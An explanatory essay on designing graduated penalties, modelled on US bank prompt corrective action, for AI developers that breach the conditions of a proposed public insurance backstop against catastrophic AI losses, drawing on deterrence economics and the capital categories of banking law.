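# Graduated sanctions for AI developers who breach the conditions of a public backstop, modeled on banking's prompt corrective action

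## What a public backstop for AI losses is, and the problem of breached conditions

A public backstop is a government promise to pay losses above what private insurance and the responsible firm can cover. The United States has such arrangements for terrorism and nuclear accidents. Since 2024, several writers have proposed one for artificial intelligence, arguing that an advanced AI system could do more damage than its developer and insurers could together pay for. In return, the government would usually set backstop conditions, such as security measures or regular disclosure. It would then have to decide what to do when a developer breaches them. The obvious response is exclusion, which means withdrawing the public cover from that developer. Whether this makes sense depends on who pays for which part of a loss.

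### How a loss moves through the layers

Insurance against very large losses comes in layers. A firm pays a premium, the price of cover, usually annually in advance. When a loss occurs, the firm first pays its retention, the part it must pay before the insurance does. Insurers like retentions because a firm with its own money at stake tends to take more care. The private insurer then pays the rest, up to the policy's limit. It may have passed on some of the risk by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Some industries also have a pool, to which all the firms contribute, and the state provides the layer above the pool.

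Suppose that an AI system causes $30 billion of damage. The amounts below are invented, but the order of payment is the usual one.

| Layer, from the first dollar up | Who pays | What the layer takes | Share of a $30 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | The developer | The first $100 million | $0.1 billion |
| Private insurance | The developer's insurers and their reinsurers | The next $400 million | $0.4 billion |
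| Industry pool | The large AI developers jointly | The next $19.5 billion | $19.5 billion |
| Public backstop | The state | Everything above $20 billion | $10 billion |

A loss of $300 million would reach only the second row. The developer would pay $100 million and its insurers $200 million, and the pool and the state would pay nothing.

The private layers of insurance for AI are thin. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Gregory Allen, Center for Strategic and International Studies, September 2026) puts the maximum cover under specialty AI policies at $25 million to $50 million per insured firm. OpenAI's cover is reportedly limited to roughly $300 million. Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.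 In its IPO filing, Anthropic also warns investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

AI losses are hard to insure partly because they may arrive together. An insurer can carry many large risks if they are independent, but one fault in a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which other companies build their products, can affect thousands of policyholders at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers account for over 80 percent of deployments. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), reinsurers can treat the failure of a foundation model like a named storm, with explicit limits on the total they will pay, or they can exclude it and leave insurers to buy separate cover.

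When the private layers run out, the developer may owe more than it has. A firm that cannot pay the damages a court may order is judgment-proof, and the prospect of damages deters it less. A developer worth $5 billion loses the same $5 billion whether its model does $30 billion of harm or $300 billion, so liability gives it no reason to prevent the additional harm. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects AI to produce an extreme version of this problem, in which few if any parties could pay for the harm afterwards. In a catastrophe that threatened human existence, the state would be judgment-proof too, so a promise to pay would be worthless and only a charge levied beforehand could help.

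An alternative to a backstop is to repair liability law. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that signal a risk of uninsurable ones, so that a developer pays for the danger while it still can. Trout doubts that this would work. Suitable smaller accidents might be hard to find, juries would have to guess how strongly they correlate with uninsurable ones, and a developer might gain more from spending on lawyers than on safety. He also points out that the government already carries the risk, because it cannot credibly promise to refuse relief to disaster victims or to let a critical sector of the economy collapse. A formal backstop would at least let it charge for that risk.

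### What the proposals ask of developers

Trout's own scheme relies mainly on price. Any developer training a model above a threshold of effective compute (the number of calculations used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms) would have to join a federal AI Disaster Insurance Program and pay a fee for each training run. The government would indemnify developers directly rather than through insurers, because Trout wants the program to shape the incentives of the firms that create the risk.

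The hard part is setting the fees. An agency would estimate the harm various disasters would do, and experts, including developers, would estimate the probabilities in a regular survey. To encourage honest answers, Trout suggests using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that rewards answers that prove more common than respondents predicted. A respondent who expects most others to be honest does best by being honest too. Developers have a motive to understate the danger because their fees depend on it, so Trout suggests that the agency exclude a developer's own estimate when calculating that developer's fee.

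He proposes penalties for two kinds of conduct. A developer that skipped the last survey may not train a new frontier model, and developers that collude over their answers face heavy fines. He names no penalty for a developer that pays its fee and then drops the safeguards the experts based their estimates on, though its next fee might rise if the experts found out.

Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, retains a role for private insurers. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry-managed pool would absorb recurring losses short of catastrophe, and federal reinsurance would cover extreme losses. This pool has a smaller role than the one in the table. Stetler presents the scheme as an alternative to licensing and prescriptive rules, with oversight through "adaptive eligibility criteria" that could tighten as the technology changes. But eligibility is normally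 yes-or-no, so unless the criteria are graded, the sanction for no longer meeting them is exclusion. The state would also be one step further removed from the developer than in Trout's plan, because reinsurance is a contract with insurers.

Trout and colleagues list a public backstop as one of four ways to finance catastrophic AI losses, alongside a mutual insurer, catastrophe bonds and a special liability regime. Their model is the US nuclear indemnity, in which private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry jointly covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest. They write that the state could ask for security requirements, transparency mandates or premium contributions in exchange for committing to the backstop in advance. It could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of AI models, which no private evaluator could produce.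 In describing the backstop, they do not say what would happen to a developer that accepted the cover and then failed to meet the security requirements.

Some of that paper's 37 authors have a commercial stake in AI insurance. Four work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells it, and others work for the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon. Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and RAND are also co-authors, though authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. Trout wrote his 2024 proposal as an independent researcher. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, discloses that he has since joined AIUC. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, written with Trout and Rune Kvist, argues for a mutual that would enforce standards and review incidents with the AI companies' own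 money at risk. All three work at AIUC, so they too have a commercial stake, though none of these interests makes the arguments wrong.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop without opening it yet. The government would first collect data on AI incidents, and federal and state officials would map the losses that businesses cannot insure, giving Congress some basis for setting three layers of cover. Developers and their insurers would bear the first part of a loss. The industry would fund the second through retrospective assessments, which are payments due only after a loss. Federal money would come last. CSIS recommends that the statute state which model failures trigger the cover, how large the combined loss must be, and which official certifies the event. As a warning, it cites a $1.4 billion insurance dispute over whether a war exclusion applied to NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack. The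 recommendation contains no comparable definition of a developer's breach and no penalty for one.

CSIS also recommends that governments license independent organizations to verify AI systems against measurable standards. A failed verification could show that a developer had broken its conditions. The nonprofit Fathom developed that idea and paid for the research. The report also takes much of its backstop design from Trout and colleagues. Trout is an author of two of the four proposals and a source for a third, so they are not all independent.

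Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who specialize in insurance law, see no need for a backstop. They argued in May 2026 that worries about the insurability of AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, since existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market should grow as it did for cyber risk. CSIS answers that a backstop that never has to pay costs nothing. That is true of payments, but a backstop could make developers less careful long before anyone drew on it. Insured firms tend to take more risk, which economists call moral hazard, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the federal terrorism insurance program has produced some. Moral hazard is a good reason to attach conditions to a backstop and enforce them.

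### US law in December 2026

No public backstop for AI losses exists in the United States. The closest equivalent is the federal terrorism insurance program, which Congress created in 2002 after insurers began excluding terrorism from commercial policies. It covers cyberattacks that the Treasury secretary certifies as acts of terrorism, so an ordinary accident with an AI model would not qualify. The program expires on December 31, 2027, though a bipartisan group of senators has introduced a bill to extend it for seven years, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported in April.

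Insurers are seeking to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed for such exclusions and that state commissioners approved more than 80 percent of requests for them. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies by November. A month earlier, the chief executive of the broker Marsh warned of "real confusion and uncertainty", according to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026).

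Congress has mostly approached AI through measures other than a public backstop. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious proposals for frontier AI in early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Their shared design does not include public insurance. An earlier bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, would require audits of large developers every six months and impose fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. These fines are somewhat graduated because they grow with each day of violation, but they are not tied to any insurance.

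The Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflict over who pays. If the loss is large enough, the judgment-proof problem suggests that the liable firm will pay only part of it, or none.

### When a developer breaks the conditions

If the state had excluded the developer a year before the $30 billion loss, for releasing a model without a required safety test, the developer would owe the top $10 billion, which it does not have. Either the victims would go unpaid or the government would pay anyway, having given up a year of premiums and information from the developer's required reports. Stetler counts earlier detection of threats among the benefits of public reinsurance, but with exclusion the government would lose that information about a firm that had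 just given it cause for concern.

Other things equal, firms that breach their safety conditions are the most likely to cause a catastrophic loss, so excluding them from the backstop removes cover where the public has most reason to want it.

The effect of exclusion on a developer depends on whether cover is compulsory. If the law requires cover, as Trout and Stetler propose, a developer that loses it can no longer lawfully train or release frontier models, so exclusion amounts to an order to shut down part of its business. Under a voluntary scheme, the developer can continue uninsured, free of the conditions it broke. Officials may dislike both outcomes enough to leave the cover in place. Bank supervisors use the term forbearance for a decision not to impose a sanction that the rules allow or call for. A developer that expects forbearance has little reason to fear exclusion.

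The main alternative is graduated sanctions, a fixed series of penalties that grow more severe as a breach worsens or continues. An authority might begin by adding a premium surcharge for the breach or raising the firm's retention, so that the firm bears more of any loss. It could also impose a deployment restriction, which limits which models the developer may release, to whom, or for what uses, or require a binding remediation plan with dates for correcting the breach. Each of these sanctions keeps the upper layers of cover in place for victims. US banking law has had such a system since 1992, called prompt corrective action, which imposes mandatory restrictions on a bank as its capital falls.

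A milder penalty is easier to impose but also easier to ignore. A developer racing a rival to release a model might treat a surcharge as one more cost of the launch, and officials who are reluctant to exclude a developer from the backstop may also find reasons to delay restricting deployment. No one has yet tried graduated sanctions under an AI backstop, so the evidence has to come from banking and other federal programs where officials have faced the same choice.

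## Why a smaller penalty can deter more than exclusion

A developer tempted to breach its conditions will compare what it stands to gain with what it expects to pay. Suppose that it has agreed to run a safety test before each release, and that skipping the test would save it $300 million, mostly by getting it to market before a rival. It pays nothing if nobody discovers the breach, and nothing if officials discover it and let it pass. A penalty therefore deters the developer only if

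p × q × S ≥ c

Here p is the chance that the authority detects the breach, q is the chance that it then imposes the penalty, S is what the penalty costs the developer, and c is what the developer saves by breaching.

Economists often leave out q, the chance that a detected breach is punished. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000), a survey of research on pollution rules, starts from a model in which a firm complies if doing so costs no more than the fine multiplied by the chance of an inspection. In that model, every violation an inspector finds leads to a fine. Exclusion requires a separate decision after a breach is detected, and officials may be reluctant to make it.

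The figures below are invented, and they assume to begin with that the authority detects every breach.

| Penalty | Cost to the developer (S) | Chance that officials impose it (q) | Expected cost after detection (q × S) | Lowest detection rate (p) that deters a $300 million breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | $10 billion | 2% | $200 million | None |
| Premium surcharge | $400 million | 90% | $360 million | 83% |

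Exclusion would hurt the developer 25 times as much as the surcharge, but the developer expects to gain $100 million from a breach that risks exclusion and to lose $60 million from one that risks the surcharge.

That is a thin margin, and it disappears if the authority misses many breaches. The surcharge works only while p × $360 million is at least $300 million, so p must be at least 83 percent. If the authority detects 80 percent of breaches, the expected cost is $288 million and the developer gains by skipping the test. If it detects half, the surcharge would have to be about $667 million to deter the developer. Exclusion would also deter the developer if officials imposed it 3 percent of the time instead of 2. The argument for the smaller penalty therefore holds only if q falls by a larger factor than S rises. In the example, exclusion is 25 times as large a penalty as the surcharge,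 but the chance that officials impose it is 45 times smaller.

S also has a ceiling, since the judgment-proof problem applies to penalties as well as damages. For a developer worth $5 billion, a 2 percent chance of exclusion is an expected loss of at most $100 million. Firms can lower the ceiling by putting risky activities into subsidiaries with few assets. Heyes cites evidence that large US corporations have done this with their most environmentally risky activities.

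### Why officials balk at the largest penalty

A threat is time-inconsistent if it makes sense to announce it but not to carry it out. Before any breach, the state wants developers to believe that it will exclude them if they break the conditions. But once a developer has missed a required test, exclusion cannot undo that. The state would lose premiums and reports, and victims would be left without cover. *Towards Time-Consistency in Bank Regulation* makes this point about banks, describing a sanction as harmful to the regulator as well as to the regulated. It treats the problem as more fundamental than regulators' poor incentives, so replacing timid officials with conscientious ones would not solve it.

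*A Positive Analysis of Bank Closure* (Mailath and Mester, 1994) models closure as a game between a bank and its regulator. In the version in the University of Copenhagen's lecture slides *Economics of Banking* (2025), the bank invests twice. Each time it can choose a safe project or a risky one, which pays more if it succeeds but is worth less on average. The regulator sees the first choice and then decides whether to close the bank. Closing it has a fixed cost, and the regulator must also cover its creditors' losses.

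If the bank would play safe the second time, the regulator does better to leave it open, so the bank's first gamble goes unpunished. If the bank would gamble again, the regulator closes it only if closing is cheap enough, because closing now means paying that cost for certain, while waiting avoids it if both gambles succeed. For example, if a safe project earns 5 percent, and a risky one has a 60 percent chance of earning 50 percent and otherwise loses everything, the model implies that the regulator closes the bank only if closing costs less than about 44 cents per dollar of deposits. A bank that knows its closure would cost more than that can gamble both times.

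If the cost of closure varies from bank to bank, q is the share of cases in which that cost is low enough for the regulator to close the bank. Excluding a developer would probably cost the public most when the developer is large and many businesses rely on its models, so q would be lowest for the firms that could do the most damage.

*Role of Relative Performance in Bank Closure Decisions* lists other explanations for forbearance: misconduct by regulators, a conflict of interest between the regulator and the taxpayer, and the value of waiting when a closure cannot be undone. An AI authority might delay for the last reason, since a developer that has lost its cover and its customers may be hard to restore.

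The chance of punishment also depends on how many firms are in trouble at once. *Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) models two banks that can lend to the same industry or to different ones. When one bank fails, the other can buy it. When both fail, the only buyers are outsiders who would run the banks less well, so the regulator may find a rescue cheaper than a sale. The banks foresee this and lend to the same industry, which makes a joint failure more likely. A small bank has more reason to copy a large one than the reverse, because it is less able to profit by surviving to buy its failed rival. *Too many to fail* cites research on US lending to developing countries before the debt crisis of 1982 to 1984, when regional banks followed the lead of 24 large ones.

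Developers could be in a similar position if they all dropped the same test to keep up with each other. An authority might exclude one of them, but excluding every leading developer would leave most of the market without public cover. Each developer would therefore be less likely to be excluded if the others had breached too.

Acharya and Yorulmazer also consider a milder penalty, in which the regulator rescues a failed bank but takes part of the owners' shares. If it takes enough, a rescue is no longer worth seeking, so the banks lend to different industries. If it takes too much, the owners have so little to gain from good investments that they choose bad ones. Smaller penalties can therefore work only within limits, and a surcharge that leaves a developer close to insolvency carries the same risk.

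### Rare and severe, or frequent and mild

The classic argument for severe penalties comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968). Catching and convicting offenders takes police, judges and juries, whereas raising a fine costs almost nothing. If offenders care only about the expected punishment, the government can halve the chance of conviction, double the penalty and get the same deterrence for less money. At the extreme, this reasoning leads to a tiny chance of an enormous penalty. For an AI backstop, that would mean employing a few auditors and threatening developers with exclusion.

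Becker himself gave reasons not to make penalties as severe as possible. Judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is very high, so raising a penalty can lower the chance that it is imposed. He noted that English law in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries prescribed death for many lesser crimes, but courts seldom imposed it. He also reported a common belief among people with judicial experience that offenders respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity. In his model, this implies that offenders like risk, which makes a small chance of a huge penalty less effective at deterring them.

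Becker counted the harm that a punishment does to people other than the offender. A fine does society very little net harm, since the public receives what the offender pays. The total harm from prison exceeds the harm to the prisoner, because taxpayers must pay for buildings and guards. In his analysis, the more a punishment harms others, the milder and more certain it should be. A surcharge is close to a fine, while exclusion is closer to prison because it also hurts future victims, who may go unpaid. By Becker's reasoning, a backstop authority should spend more on detection and rely less on exclusion than his simplest case suggests.

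George Stigler, Becker's colleague at the University of Chicago, objected that severe penalties for small offenses remove the reason not to commit large ones. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974) gives the example of a thief who loses a hand for stealing $5 and so might as well steal $5,000. Stigler used the term marginal deterrence for what this thief lacks, an additional penalty for a worse offense.

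Suppose a developer has already filed an incident report late. If the penalty for any breach is exclusion, the developer risks nothing more by skipping the safety test as well. If the penalty is instead $50 million for a late report and $400 million for a skipped test, skipping the test adds $350 million. With a 90 percent chance of having to pay, the expected increase is $315 million, slightly more than the $300 million the developer would save by skipping the test.

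Marginal deterrence also affects whether firms report their own problems. Heyes describes a model by Livernois and McKenna (1999) in which a firm's pollution-control machine breaks down and the firm must decide whether to report it. If the fine for the breakdown is too high, firms keep quiet and more machines stay broken. Heyes makes the same point about tanker captains, who might hide an oil spill, hoping nobody traces it to them, and delay the cleanup as a result. An AI developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in a released model faces a similar choice, and the threat of exclusion gives it a strong reason to say nothing.

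Severe penalties can also reduce p by encouraging firms to evade inspection. In another model that Heyes describes, firms spend money to make themselves harder to inspect, for example by building clean but useless areas for inspectors to sample. Raising the penalty can increase this spending enough to make pollution worse. Firms can also spend more on lawyers, which reduces q. A developer facing a $10 billion loss would have good reason to spend on both evasion and lawyers.

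*Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) shows that when deterrence is already weak, reducing penalties for corporations that report themselves or adopt compliance programs can make misconduct more profitable and increase the harm. In the example, if officials collect the surcharge nine times in ten, a discount of more than a sixth for firms that report their own breaches would make it profitable to skip the test and then confess.

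### Penalties that depend on a firm's record

Sometimes the law or politics keeps every penalty below what a firm saves by breaching. Winston Harrington's 1988 model, which Heyes explains in detail, shows how a regulator could still get some compliance. Harrington wanted to explain why US firms seemed to obey pollution rules most of the time although regulators rarely punished them. In an average year, Connecticut officials knew of 800 violations but assessed penalties in only 21 cases, and the average penalty was $221.

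In the model, the regulator sorts firms into a good group and a bad group based on their last inspection. When it catches a firm in the good group breaking the rules, it moves the firm to the bad group without a fine. A firm in the bad group faces the maximum fine for another violation but returns to the good group if it complies. It therefore has two reasons to comply: to avoid the fine and to regain more lenient treatment.

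Suppose complying costs a developer $300 million a year, the maximum fine is $160 million, inspectors catch every violation, and the developer values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. If the authority fined every violation, the developer would violate every year, because the fine is less than the cost of complying. Under Harrington's scheme, a developer that starts in the bad group can instead comply this year, violate next year without a fine, return to the bad group and comply again. Alternating like this forever costs about $1,579 million in present value, compared with $1,600 million for paying the fine every year. So the developer complies every other year, and the authority never collects a fine.

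Compliance half the time might be tolerable for a factory's emissions, but much less so for safety tests, since a single untested model could cause the loss that the backstop exists to cover. Harrington's model also relies on firms calculating carefully. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested it in a laboratory and found that participants' compliance changed less sharply than the theory predicts. They attribute the difference to bounded rationality, meaning that people do not work out the best strategy exactly. Harrington's idea is most useful as a supplement, since a firm's record can make a limited penalty deter more but cannot replace a penalty of adequate size.

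Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite gave graduated sanctions their best-known form in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Their enforcement pyramid starts with persuasion at the base, where regulators settle most cases, and rises through warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties and suspension of a license to its permanent loss. A regulator moves up when a firm refuses to cooperate and back down when the firm reforms. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that a regulator with only a drastic sanction would often find it politically impossible to use, and that firms would know this. But they kept the drastic sanction at the top because they expected firms to cooperate more readily at the base if harsher penalties could follow.

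The formula supports keeping exclusion in reserve. If the authority still excludes the developer in 2 percent of cases and collects the $400 million surcharge in 90 percent, the expected cost after detection is $560 million. The combination would deter the developer if the authority detected at least 54 percent of breaches, whereas the surcharge alone would require 83 percent. This assumes that officials remain as willing to exclude developers when they can impose a surcharge instead. They may become less willing, because a surcharge gives them a respectable way to avoid the harder decision.

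### If nobody believes the last sanction

A series of sanctions may be no more believable than its final step. Suppose an authority restricts the deployments of a developer that refuses to pay a surcharge, and threatens to exclude the developer if it ignores the restriction. If the developer does not believe the authority will exclude it, it can safely ignore the restriction, so it has no reason to pay the surcharge either.

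This reasoning holds only if the authority can enforce each sanction solely by threatening the next one. But the law can make a surcharge a debt to the government, so that a court can order payment and seize assets if the developer refuses. The authority could also require a deposit when the cover begins and deduct the surcharge from it. A court can order a developer to obey a deployment restriction and punish it for contempt if it does not. Under these arrangements, the developer has to consider whether the government will go to court, which is a much smaller step than withdrawing the public backstop.

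A modest debt is also easier to collect. A developer worth $5 billion can pay $400 million, but no court can extract $10 billion from it. Officials must still be willing to start the case, and they may hesitate if the developer is important to the economy or the military. Enforcing the debt also won't stop a developer that is glad to pay and keep breaching. The authority then needs a larger surcharge or a restriction that the developer cannot pay to avoid. If neither works, deterrence again depends on whether the developer believes it would be excluded.

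### When a fine becomes a price

A penalty that a firm can easily afford may do more harm than no penalty. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centers closed at 4 p.m., but some parents came late, so a teacher had to stay with their children. For the first four weeks, the researchers only recorded late pickups. Six centers, chosen at random, then began fining parents who came at least ten minutes late, adding 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child to their monthly bill. The other four centers served as a control group. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centers dropped the fine without explanation.

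| Late pickups per center per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pickups doubled in the centers with the fine and stayed high after it ended, while the control group changed little. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have stopped seeing the teacher's extra time as a kindness they should not abuse and started seeing it as a service they could buy. Or they may have inferred from the small fine that the owner would do nothing worse. Their contracts did not specify a penalty for lateness, so before the fine, a parent who was often late might have feared something serious, such as the child's exclusion from the center.

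"A Fine Is a Price" models that second explanation as a game with two kinds of owner. A severe owner can exclude a child, while a mild one can only charge a fine smaller than what the delay is worth to the parents. Parents do not know which kind they face, so at first they limit their lateness. When the owner charges a fine, they conclude that she is mild and start coming as late as they like. Withdrawing the fine does not reduce their lateness, because they still believe she is mild.

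This finding is a serious warning for a backstop authority. A small surcharge could convince developers that officials are unwilling to exclude them, and so weaken the one fear that was restraining them. But the effect depends on the size of the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness, and the one they studied was below a baby-sitter's hourly rate. It was also flat. Parents more than ten minutes late paid the same amount however late they were, so the fine provided no marginal deterrence.

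A French town got the opposite result with a different fine. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, studied Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, which began fining late parents at its 32 municipal children's centers in January 2013. The fine was 1 to 10 euros per quarter-hour, rising with family income, and the town added it to ordinary bills. The town also reserved the right to exclude children whose parents were repeatedly late, without specifying when it would do so, but it excluded nobody in the first year. Late pickups fell by about 40 percent, from an estimated 159 a month to 96.

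Deschamps and Pénin had full records for 2012 from only 11 centers and extrapolated to the rest. The study had no control group, and late pickups rose at three of those 11 centers. The town had also spent a year consulting parents and explaining how lateness affected staff, so the result cannot be attributed entirely to the design of the fine. Still, it is what the formula predicts for a penalty that is nearly certain, increases with the offense and is backed by the threat of exclusion.

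Companies differ from parents, but the people who run them may want to obey the law for its own sake, even if shareholders feel little guilt about a late safety report. *Certainty of Punishment*, which concerns environmental regulation, cites research showing that monetary incentives can weaken such motives, especially when the sums are small. A token surcharge could therefore be worse than none if an AI developer's managers had been taking the conditions seriously.

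The surcharge should at least exceed what the developer saves by breaching the conditions, after allowing for the chance that the developer isn't caught or doesn't pay. If officials choose a surcharge when they could have chosen exclusion, a developer may reasonably conclude that they are lenient. The developer can't infer from a surcharge whether officials would go further when a statute requires them to start with one.

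## How prompt corrective action works

US bank supervisors have worked under a statute called prompt corrective action (PCA) since December 1992. It restricts a bank according to its capital, the money that absorbs its losses before depositors or their insurer lose anything. As capital shrinks, the bank loses the freedom to pay dividends and to grow. If capital keeps shrinking, supervisors must intervene more forcefully, and once it falls to a fixed level they must normally close the bank.

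### Why Congress limited supervisors' choices

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits at US banks, generally up to $250,000 per depositor. When a bank fails, the FDIC repays insured depositors from the Deposit Insurance Fund, which banks finance through premiums. Until 1989, a separate federal agency insured savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which mostly made home mortgages. Many thrifts had lent at fixed rates for up to 30 years. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, they had to pay depositors more than those mortgages earned, and many became effectively insolvent. Officials let many of them stay open, partly because the insurer could not afford to close them.

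The thrift and banking crisis cost the insurance funds more than $125 billion, according to *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1996), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The fund that insured banks fell from $18.3 billion at the end of 1987 to a deficit of $6.9 billion at the end of 1991, according to the FDIC's *Annual Report 2024*.

Delay was expensive because a firm near insolvency has good reason to gamble. Suppose a thrift has $1,000 million of assets and owes depositors $990 million, which leaves $10 million of capital. It can invest $100 million in a property development that has a 40 percent chance of doubling in value and a 60 percent chance of becoming worthless. On average, the project loses $20 million. But if it fails, the owners lose only their $10 million and the insurer pays the other $90 million. If it succeeds, the owners have $110 million. Gambling raises the expected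 value of the owners' stake from $10 million to $44 million, while the insurer expects to lose $54 million.

With $100 million of capital, the owners would bear the whole loss, and the same project would reduce the expected value of their stake to $80 million. In this example, the gamble appeals to owners only when capital is below about $67 million. A supervisor who waits until the capital is nearly gone has to deal with owners who gain from taking risks. Deposit insurance premiums did nothing to discourage such risks, because until the 1990s every bank paid the same rate regardless of its risk.

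Supervisors had the power to intervene earlier but often did not use it. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half, supervision neither improved the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying problems. The regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with bank managers. GAO concluded that regulators should have used stronger measures in 37 cases, some of which involved repeated violations. The most forceful actions usually improved a bank's condition, but regulators took them inconsistently.

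The economists George Benston and George Kaufman had already proposed a remedy that became known as structured early intervention and resolution. Supervisors would sort banks by capital, intervene more firmly at each lower level, and close a bank while it still had some capital left. Shareholders would then bear nearly all the losses and lose control before the insurer's money was at risk. Benston and Kaufman also wanted banks to value their assets at market prices so that losses would appear sooner.

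Congress adopted the series of interventions, but not market valuation, in December 1991. It added section 38 to the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, in Title 12 of the U.S. Code. The section's stated purpose is to resolve banks' problems "at the least possible long-term loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund."

### The five capital categories

Section 38 defines five categories but lets regulators set most of the numerical thresholds. The ratios below come from *Prompt Corrective Action* in the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's (OCC) rules for national banks. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC have matching rules for the state banks they supervise.

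| Category | Total capital, risk-weighted | Tier 1 capital, risk-weighted | Common equity Tier 1, risk-weighted | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
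| Critically undercapitalized | — | — | — | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less |

Tier 1 capital is mainly common shares and retained profits, plus some preferred shares. Common equity Tier 1 leaves out the preferred shares, while total capital adds weaker protection against losses, such as certain long-term debt. The leverage ratio divides Tier 1 capital by all the bank's assets at full value. The other three ratios count safer assets at less than full value. A $200,000 mortgage with a risk weight of 50 percent, for example, counts as $100,000.

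A bank's weakest ratio determines its category. A bank with a leverage ratio of 9 percent is still undercapitalized if its total risk-weighted ratio is 7.9 percent. To count as well capitalized, a bank must also not be under a formal order to maintain a specific level of capital. The largest banks must also meet a second leverage ratio that includes commitments outside the balance sheet.

Small banks that qualify can choose a special leverage ratio for community banks. Meeting it makes them well capitalized without any risk-weighted calculation, as the OCC's *Bulletin 2026-15* (2026) explains. The FDIC's *Agencies Finalize Changes to Community Bank Leverage Ratio* announced a cut in that ratio from 9 to 8 percent, and Consumer Finance Monitor's *OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC Finalize Revisions to the Community Bank Leverage* (2026) reports that the cut took effect on July 1, 2026.

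Regulators set the threshold for the bottom category at 2 percent of total assets, the lowest level Congress permits. The U.S. Code lets them set it as high as 65 percent of the minimum leverage ratio, which is 2.6 percent with a 4 percent minimum.

A bank enters a category when it receives notice or when the rules treat it as having notice, usually on the date its quarterly financial report is due or when examiners deliver their report. A bank that suffers a serious loss between reports has 15 days to tell the OCC that its category may have changed.

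### One bank's decline

A hypothetical bank has $1,000 million of assets and $945 million of debts, mostly deposits. This example assumes that only the leverage ratio matters and that the bank's tangible equity equals its Tier 1 capital. Each loss reduces the bank's assets and capital by the same amount.

| | Capital | Assets | Leverage ratio | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $55 million | $1,000 million | 5.5% | Well capitalized |
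| After losing $20 million | $35 million | $980 million | 3.6% | Undercapitalized |
| After losing another $10 million | $25 million | $970 million | 2.6% | Significantly undercapitalized |
| After losing another $8 million | $17 million | $962 million | 1.8% | Critically undercapitalized |

At 5.5 percent, the bank is largely free to run its business, but no bank may pay a dividend, buy back shares or pay management fees to its controlling owner if the payment would leave it undercapitalized. This bank could pay out at most about $15.6 million, which would reduce its leverage ratio to 4 percent. The limit stops owners from withdrawing their money just before the insurer needs it. A regulator may make an exception for a share buyback if the bank issues at least as much new stock and its finances improve as a result.

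The first $20 million loss takes the bank straight past the adequately capitalized category. At 3.6 percent, it can pay no dividends and has 45 days to submit a capital restoration plan. In the plan, the bank must explain how it will become adequately capitalized, how much capital it will have each year, and what business it will do in the meantime. The agency generally has 60 days to decide whether to accept the plan. It may do so only if the assumptions are realistic, the plan is likely to work, and the bank would not become appreciably riskier. The bank could reach 4 percent by raising about $4.4 million of new capital or by selling $105 million of assets at their stated value to repay debts.

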